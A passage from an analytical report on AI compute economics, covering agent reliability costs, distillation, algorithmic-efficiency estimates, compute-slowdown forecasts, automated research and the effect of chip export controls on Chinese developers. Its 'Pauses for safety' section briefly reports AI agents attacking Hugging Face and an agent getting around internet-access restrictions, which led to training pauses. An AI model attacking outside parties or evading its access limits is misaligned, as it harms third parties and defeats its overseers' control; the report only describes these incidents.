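Reliability matters even more for long tasks. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a rough model that its author has since revised, combines inference costs with the idea that an agent's reliability has a half-life. If the agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one half-life. The cost per success then grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of hiring a person to do it grows only in proportion to the length.

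To take an example with invented figures, suppose compute costs a tenth of the wage for each hour of human work, and checking takes a tenth of the time a person would need for the task. The agent is then cheaper than a person for tasks of up to about 2.3 half-lives. Free compute would extend this only to 3.3, because someone would still have to check all the failed attempts. Doubling the half-life would double the length of the longest task the agent can do more cheaply than a person. For tasks that a computer can check, though, cheaper compute still helps a great deal.

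### Which limits are specific to inference

Training and inference use the same chips, memory and electricity, so a shortage of any of them limits both. The shortage can limit inference more severely if the best models have to generate long answers. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord points out that if each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. The first AI systems able to do a whole job as well as a person might then be scarce and more expensive than the person.

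Other limits apply mainly to inference. Someone has to value each answer enough to pay for its computation and checking. Long answers also take time to generate, and extra chips can't shorten that time by much. But inference can run at scattered sites, and a company can choose to spend more only where the result is worth the cost. It can spend a thousand times as much on an important proof as on an ordinary question, whereas a larger pre-trained model costs more to run on every question.

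### Training expensive answers into cheaper models

Developers can avoid paying repeatedly for long reasoning by distilling it, which means training a smaller model to imitate an expensive model's written solutions. This also avoids the main weakness Ord describes in RL, because the smaller model can learn from every token of a solution instead of only from whether it was right. Press reports suggest OpenAI used o1 this way to produce training data for o3.

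A model can also learn to reach the same answer with less reasoning. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and that models are getting better at problems they must answer without writing out steps. Ord's comparison of Sonnet 3.7 with its predecessor doesn't include these savings, because they appear only in later models.

Distillation works less well outside the tasks that developers train on. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the measured falls in cost are probably somewhat exaggerated. Models below a certain size also probably can't be good general agents, however well they are trained. Long software projects and other agent tasks take many steps even when the model knows exactly what to do, so shorter reasoning can't eliminate their cost.

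Distillation alone only spreads abilities that some model already has. To go further, a developer can have the distilled model reason at length on harder problems and train the next model on the results. If this works repeatedly, much of today's inference spending becomes an investment in training, and the recurring cost Ord describes keeps shrinking. It is most likely to work in mathematics and programming, because in other fields developers cannot easily tell which of the expensive answers are worth training on.

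## How much slower compute growth would slow progress

If compute grows more slowly, AI progress should slow by a smaller proportion, because progress also comes from better methods. How much smaller depends mainly on whether developers can keep finding better methods without a fast-growing supply of chips.

### Growth accounting

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute growth drops to 2.5-fold and efficiency keeps growing threefold, effective compute still grows 7.5-fold.

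That halves the growth factor but not the speed of progress, because growth compounds. Comparing logarithms gives the loss of speed:

$$1 - \frac{\ln 7.5}{\ln 15} \approx 26\%$$

A hundredfold increase in effective compute would then take 2.3 years instead of 1.7.

The faster methods improve, the less a compute slowdown matters, provided the improvement doesn't depend on compute. The last column below shows the case where it does, and efficiency gains slow in proportion to compute. In both columns, compute growth drops from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year.

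| Efficiency gain per year before the slowdown | Loss of speed if gains continue | Loss of speed if gains slow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30% | 43% |
| 3-fold | 26% | 43% |
| 10-fold | 18% | 43% |
| 50-fold | 13% | 43% |

### How fast methods improve

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually compare many models and attribute to better methods whatever improvement training compute can't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, did this for pre-training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the time horizons of AI agents, which also reflect later stages of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Ho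 later reviewed the published estimates and gave his best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3-fold | not given here | pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2- to 37-fold | all training |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold | all training |
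| MIRI | not a single figure | 16- to 60-fold | catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 |

MIRI's figures are high partly because a developer that is behind can catch up by training on the output of a better model. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT with 3% of the training compute BERT needed. The developer of the best model has no better model to learn from, so the lower estimates are probably more relevant to the frontier.

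All of these estimates are weak. The error bars for pre-training alone run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, mainly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. Ho's 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this biases the result, and Ho accepts that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

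A simpler comparison supports a rate of at least a few times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From this, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

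### Whether better methods depend on larger runs

Ho's 2024 study implied that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements had less than a twofold effect. All the changes they tested together made training only 7.9 times as efficient, even including the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they didn't test raised the total to about 76 times.

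The missing factor of nearly 300 could come from methods that help more in larger runs. In a second set of experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the researchers trained both to a lower loss. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023 gave an advantage of 352-fold. A better balance of model size and training text multiplied the gain by another 3.7, a factor that also grows with scale. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the better balance accounted for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

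Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, simply because compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If compute grew only about twofold a year, the same relationship would give about 28%. The model's advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold however fast compute grows.

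The conclusion is extrapolated from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP to runs about 100,000 times larger. Ho's 2024 study looked for improvements that grow with scale and found the effect negligible. Models also kept improving in 2025 without much growth in the training compute of the best ones, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent improvements do. The evidence for scale dependence does not seem conclusive, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls it that.

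Slower compute growth could also make new methods harder to discover. A method that only helps in large runs may look useless in a small test. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research at the University of Chicago in which the improvements that helped most at scale also needed the most compute to find and validate.

On the other hand, researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as many academics already do. A future slowdown may therefore hurt progress less than past dependence on scale suggests.

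### GPT-5 as a test

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. This broke with OpenAI's usual pattern of hundredfold increases between generations. Another such increase would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pre-training, according to Transformer, a publication about AI.

Performance kept improving anyway. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The highest score rose from about 142 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply that the index rises about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, an 8-point gain would normally take more than three times as much compute.

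The most likely explanation is better post-training, the training done after pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning techniques could let a developer match a model's earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million and get the same result. OpenAI could then use some of the saving to improve on GPT-4.5's performance.

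Such a large saving is hard to repeat because post-training doesn't stay a small expense. Epoch AI cites one estimate that it is growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon make up most of the cost of training.

GPT-5 also doesn't show that progress can continue without more compute, because OpenAI's total research compute was still growing. The company was projected to spend about $9 billion on it in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. Some of that paid for experiments that made GPT-5 possible but aren't counted in the compute for its final training run. A larger model may have generated training data for GPT-5, and GPT-5 can use more compute at inference than older models did. Developers may also have tuned their models to benchmarks, which would make the index rise faster than general ability.

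GPT-4.5 also did not show that larger pre-training runs had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how scores rise with pre-training compute, and GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the estimate predicted. But Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI was disappointed because GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its products and had strong commercial reasons to use it first.

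### Forecasts under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of how slower compute growth would affect the time horizons that METR measures. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, A, improves according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means additional experiments help more, and a larger β means improvements get harder to find as methods get better. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If experimental compute stops growing, yearly percentage gains in efficiency shrink towards zero.

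The model also assumes that time horizons follow a power law in effective compute and that experiments and training runs keep fixed shares of research compute. The logarithmic growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to that of compute. Halving the rate for compute, from fivefold to 2.2-fold growth a year, would lengthen the doubling time for time horizons from 7 months to 14. Going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks, about 167 working hours, requires 7.4 doublings, which would take 8.6 years instead of 4.3.

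Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information. Under these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

| Length of task | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | about 2 years |
| One month | 50% | about 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month | 80% | about 7 years |

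Harder milestones come later, so more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed. The delays are longer in a version of the model that includes diminishing returns to training compute, where the milestone of one-week tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

The researchers tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but use nearly the same methods. A common slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The more important assumption is that only experimental compute drives better methods. Accounting for human researchers changes the result only slightly. If compute growth halves while staff numbers keep growing, growth in time horizons falls by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up research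 enough to overcome a shortage of compute.

The forecast dates already look too late. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. One-month tasks are 3.4 doublings beyond that, so even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, models would reach them in spring 2028, around when the projected slowdown begins. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024. Compute growth did not speed up to match, so time horizons don't seem to follow compute as closely as the model assumes, at least over a few years. A later slowdown could still have the predicted effect on harder milestones.

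### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

If AI can do the work of researchers, a company could have far more research labour without hiring anyone. Whether this makes up for scarce compute depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

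F is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

In the table below, both inputs have equal weight, compute stays fixed and research output starts at 1.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
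|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double research output. If the compute available for experiments halved, ten times the labour would still leave output about 5% lower than before. At an elasticity above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

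Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

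But researchers may need experiments close in size to the latest models, and those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as each operation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of total compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

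The data are too poor to decide between the two results. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

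Even a reliable estimate from this period would be little help in predicting progress at a company with thousands of AI researchers for every human researcher. The AI researchers might choose experiments better or learn as much from smaller ones. If they could get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many on the same chips.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A company short of compute has to divide it between AI labour and experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models automated research but leaves out limits on experimental compute, so it can't show whether more AI labour would overcome them.

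### Is AI improving itself fast enough?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated whether AI's contribution to research could keep progress accelerating even if human labour and compute stopped growing. This would require

$$r \times e \times s > 1$$

Here r is how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort, e is how much research effort rises with each additional point on Epoch AI's index, and s is how many points the index gains when better methods raise the natural logarithm of efficiency by one. They take s to be 6.5, and they set r to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. With these values, progress would keep accelerating if each additional point raised research effort by more than about 15%.

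The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, and if it were really twofold, it would be about 4% per point.

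The 15% threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, because companies have begun to use much more AI in research, and that would raise the threshold again. The calculation therefore can't rule out that a self-sustaining acceleration is close. It also assumes that better methods help without larger training runs, which the work on scale dependence gives reason to doubt.

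Tests of AI agents so far show quickly diminishing returns. In one METR experiment, agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found some improvements cheaply, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' improvements cost more at first, around $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, but their returns diminished much more slowly. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a similar pattern for research as a whole, with more repetition and wasted work as companies add agents and compute. These limits could weaken as models improve, but they suggest that AI labour doesn't yet make up for slow growth in compute.

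### Pauses for safety

In 2026, some training stopped for reasons unrelated to chip supply. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

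Two weeks is less than 4% of a year, so the August pause alone should have little effect on annual trends. Longer pauses could leave a gap in large training runs that looks like the result of a chip shortage. Researchers may not be able to tell the difference from rental prices, because a company can use the idle chips to serve customers. If progress slows in 2027, as Ord expects for other reasons, researchers will need to know when companies chose not to train to estimate how much of the slowdown came from compute.

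## What chip shortages have done to Chinese developers

Chinese AI companies offer a rough test of how much a chip shortage slows progress. They have many capable researchers, but since 2022 the United States has restricted which chips they can buy. The test is rough because the supply of chips was not the only thing that changed. The US revised its rules several times, Chinese companies found other ways to use the banned chips, and the Chinese government turned away chips that the US had approved.

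### Which chips China could buy

Nvidia responded to US export controls by making weaker chips for China, such as the H20, but the US blocked even that chip for part of 2025. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which performs several times better than the H20, according to The Tech Portal's *Nvidia gears up to resume AI chip sales to China from 2026* (2025). He never approved the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

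Since January 2026, US officials have reviewed applications to export H200 chips to China case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. China can receive at most half as many chips as American customers, and the chips must pass through the US for testing and a 25% tariff. Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests checking the last condition by converting the exported chips into the parts they use. For example, 600,000 H200s contain as much high-bandwidth memory as about 290,000 B300s.

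Few H200s reached China. By May 2026, the US had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy them, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wants them to use Chinese chips and reportedly fears hidden vulnerabilities in American ones. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips. That would be about 70,000 chips at $34,000 each, the price of Nvidia's flagship in 2022. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

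If China has about 10% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the waiting chips would have increased its stock by nearly a third. Part of the shortage in 2026 was therefore Beijing's choice.

On 16 November, the US issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through foreign data centers. A day later, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China but gave no reason. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

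### What limits Huawei

Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* (Tom's Hardware) reports estimates that Huawei used shell companies to get about 3 million processor dies from TSMC in 2024, enough for up to 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips. Huawei has since turned to SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, but US curbs on chipmaking equipment limit how fast production can grow.

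In 2025, analysts expected Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon to make just over a million accelerators in 2026 if everything went to plan. Even if all were as fast as Huawei's newest chips, they would have the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, or 4% of what the world added in 2025.

Memory is probably the harder problem. The US bars SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron from selling HBM to China, and no Chinese company can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, has reportedly started trial production of HBM3E, the generation used in the B300. Huawei designs its own HBM but doesn't disclose who makes it.

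Chinese chip companies are increasingly buying HBM on the grey market at several times the normal price, according to sources cited in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The chip does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100 but has somewhat more memory bandwidth (4 TB per second), so it is better suited to generating answers than to training. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews. Together they would match about 80,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, fewer than xAI had at its first Colossus site.

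### What Chinese companies say about the shortage

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the larger version, Pro, as for the smaller one, Flash. It was unusually direct about the reason, blaming "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and expected Pro's price to fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in quantity later in the year. But only a month later it announced that it would permanently cut Pro's price by 75%, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*. DeepSeek may have found more capacity or cheaper ways to run the model, or customers may have been unwilling to pay the original price.

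ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also seems to be short of compute. One of its smaller suppliers, Iluvatar CoreX, doubled its shipments to 100,000 GPUs in 2026 and gave up chips meant for its own use, according to a source quoted in The Standard. Tang Jie of Z.ai (Zhipu AI) said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### How DeepSeek saves compute

DeepSeek's best-known methods reduce the work of using earlier text. The older one, multi-head latent attention, compresses the cache in DeepSeek-V3. For each token, it stores a short list of numbers from which the model can recover the keys and values.

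V4 also stores fewer entries. Its first technique, compressed sparse attention, merges every four tokens into one entry, so a text of a million tokens becomes 250,000 entries. A fast index then picks the most relevant entries, and the model reads only those and a short stretch of recent uncompressed text. The second technique, heavily compressed attention, merges many more tokens into each entry, but the model reads every entry, as *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) explains. If it merged 100 tokens at a time, the model would read 10,000 entries for the same text. V4's layers alternate between the two techniques, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so some process a few passages in detail while others process the whole text coarsely.

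According to OhmyNews, V4 needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, when the text is a million tokens long. The saving should be smaller for short texts, where attention is a small part of the computation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compresses the cache further, using a new version of the first technique in 38 of the model's 40 layers.

V4-Pro also saves compute in training because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 9.7×10^24 FLOP, which implies about 33 trillion training tokens under the formula 6ND. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 33 times as much compute. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters would need fewer of them to perform equally well.

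All of these methods save money as well as chips, so DeepSeek might have developed them even without export controls. It also published them, which lets American developers apply the same methods to far more hardware.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The most cited figure is Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. "Not clearly better" means that the open-weight model beats the older model in at least 5% of cases when Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark scores. This test is generous to open-weight models, and the lag grows to six months if they must have the higher score.

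This measure leaves out closed Chinese models and includes American open-weight ones, so it doesn't track China alone, although the top open-weight models in this period, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, were Chinese. Another Epoch AI estimate, *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023*, covers Chinese models specifically. Meta's open-weight Llama models may explain part of the difference between the two estimates in earlier years.

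The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives newer results from the autumn.

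| Measurement | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | open-weight and closed models on many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months | Chinese and American models |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | open-weight and closed models on hacking |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | about 7 months | open-weight and closed models on furniture assembly from photos |
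| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | open-weight and closed models on hacking |

The true gap is probably larger than the four-month figure. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some private tests may use services that make open-weight models perform worse. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and these don't appear in Epoch AI's comparison.

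How Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, compares with the leading American models depends on the test. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that it rivaled them on key benchmarks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it was significantly below them at hacking.

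This kind of lag can also be measured only after a model has caught up. AISI's results show how long GLM-5.2 took to match Opus 4.6, but not how long Chinese models will take to match Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which were a much larger step up in hacking ability.

### Does efficiency make up for missing chips?

Some comparisons suggest that chips hardly matter. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with an estimated 11 times as much compute. Chinese developers also do well at equal compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other and used almost the same amount of compute, but Qwen scored 146 and gpt-oss scored 141. However, the error ranges for those two scores overlap, and gpt-oss was not OpenAI's best model.

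The comparison with GPT-5, adjusted for Kimi's slightly lower score, implies that efficiency improved about 95-fold a year, well above the 60-fold that is MIRI's highest estimate for developers catching up. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative, so the real difference may be smaller. Moonshot probably also benefited from work done elsewhere.

Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that efficiency closes a gap only if it helps the company with fewer chips more than its rival. If both gain equally, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Scarcity may push researchers to try riskier ideas, but companies with more compute can run more experiments, pay more for talent and copy what DeepSeek publishes.

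Epoch AI's index can be used to estimate how much of that difference Chinese developers have overcome. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, and a tenfold increase in training compute is worth about 15, so the gap corresponds to about 3.4 times as much compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. If the typical difference is about tenfold, Chinese developers make up for roughly a factor of three. This estimate is rough because it compares a company's total spending with the compute for single models.

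### Training on rivals' outputs

That factor most plausibly comes from training on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens. By comparison, about 4 billion were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Ho estimates that training this way can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold.

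The method works less well for much smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 69.7%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored only 28.9%. Developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training on rivals' outputs may explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking.

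Chinese developers also benefit from knowing what has worked elsewhere. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap therefore moves in cycles, opening when a leading company finds a new approach and closing as others work out how to copy it. If so, a short lag at the end of a cycle is poor evidence that chips don't matter.

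### Rented and smuggled chips

Some Chinese developers also seem to have used chips that the US doesn't let them import. In November 2026, UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported traces of Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, arranged in a way that depends on how many processing units the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 units for Hopper chips such as the H200 and 148 or 152 for Blackwell.

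Some of these numbers stay almost unchanged through training, so DePue could try to reproduce them. On a Blackwell B300, he recreated 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's parameters, 445 of them exactly, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). An H100 could not reproduce them. No outside group has yet fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

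The match is strong evidence of which chip generated the starting numbers, but a developer could have done the rest of the training on other hardware. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers warning that the traces don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Renting Blackwell chips abroad was apparently legal at the time.

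The scale of smuggling is uncertain. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* reports that Epoch AI estimated about 2 million advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That seems very high, since China's total compute in Epoch AI's import-based figures is about 2 million H100-equivalents.

Blackwell chips also don't seem essential for keeping up. The newest Z.ai model that DePue examined showed traces of Hopper chips, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led all open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index in October.

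On balance, the evidence suggests that the chip shortage has hurt Chinese developers, but that borrowed ideas, rivals' outputs and foreign chips have softened its effect on their best models. A company short of chips can still give its best model priority, so the shortage should mainly limit its capacity to serve customers and run experiments, which benchmarks don't measure. DeepSeek's comments on capacity and ByteDance's search for GPUs are consistent with this, but outsiders can't tell how many experiments Chinese researchers have had to forgo.

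### What evidence would separate the explanations

The November rule on remote access creates a better test of whether rented Blackwell chips kept the lag short. If they did, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant should fall behind Chinese companies whose models have Hopper traces, such as Alibaba and Z.ai. The effect would take months to appear, because companies may already have trained their next models. If Alibaba and Z.ai had been renting their Hopper chips abroad, the effect would also be hard to see.

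Researchers could measure the effect of training on rivals' outputs by building two identical models with the same compute, training only one on a stronger model's answers, and comparing them on private benchmarks. American companies' unreleased models allow a weaker test. If Chinese developers depend on American models' outputs, they should take longer to match a model they can't query.

Full accounts of research compute, including rented chips and failed experiments, would show whether Chinese developers need less compute. A capable model trained entirely on Chinese hardware would help too. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 on its own AI chips, but judging how efficient the training was would require knowing how many chips it used and for how long. If Huawei's new chips let DeepSeek serve many more customers while its models stay just as far behind, the shortage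 probably limited its service more than its research.

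## How much AI companies still publish

DeepSeek publishes many of the methods that let it manage with fewer chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal much less about theirs, although Google researchers published the basic design that all four companies' language models use.

"Openness" can mean at least five things, and a company can be open in one sense but not in others. Meta, for example, let anyone download Llama 4 but published no technical report on it.

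| Kind of openness | What outsiders get from it | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | A rough measure of how much research a company shares | No clear fall across the industry |
| Methods | Enough detail to use a technique themselves | Fell at leading American companies, though it is unclear how far |
| Model size and training compute | The numbers needed to work out cost and efficiency | Fell sharply |
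| Weights | A model they can run and modify | Rose, but rarely for the best American models |
| Safety reports | Test results on dangerous abilities and safeguards | More common, but uneven in quality |

### From the transformer to GPT-4

In 2017, eight Google researchers introduced the transformer in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. They described the design in enough detail for others to build it, released code, and reported their largest model's size (213 million parameters) and training compute (about 2.3×10^19 FLOP). OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later.

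Developers then gave up openness one kind at a time. In 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but held back the full model for nine months over concerns about misuse. It never released GPT-3's weights, but its 2020 paper still gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the number of training tokens (300 billion) and the total compute. In 2022, DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best balance between model size and training text, and published the results. Any developer could use the resulting rule of about 20 tokens per parameter to save compute.

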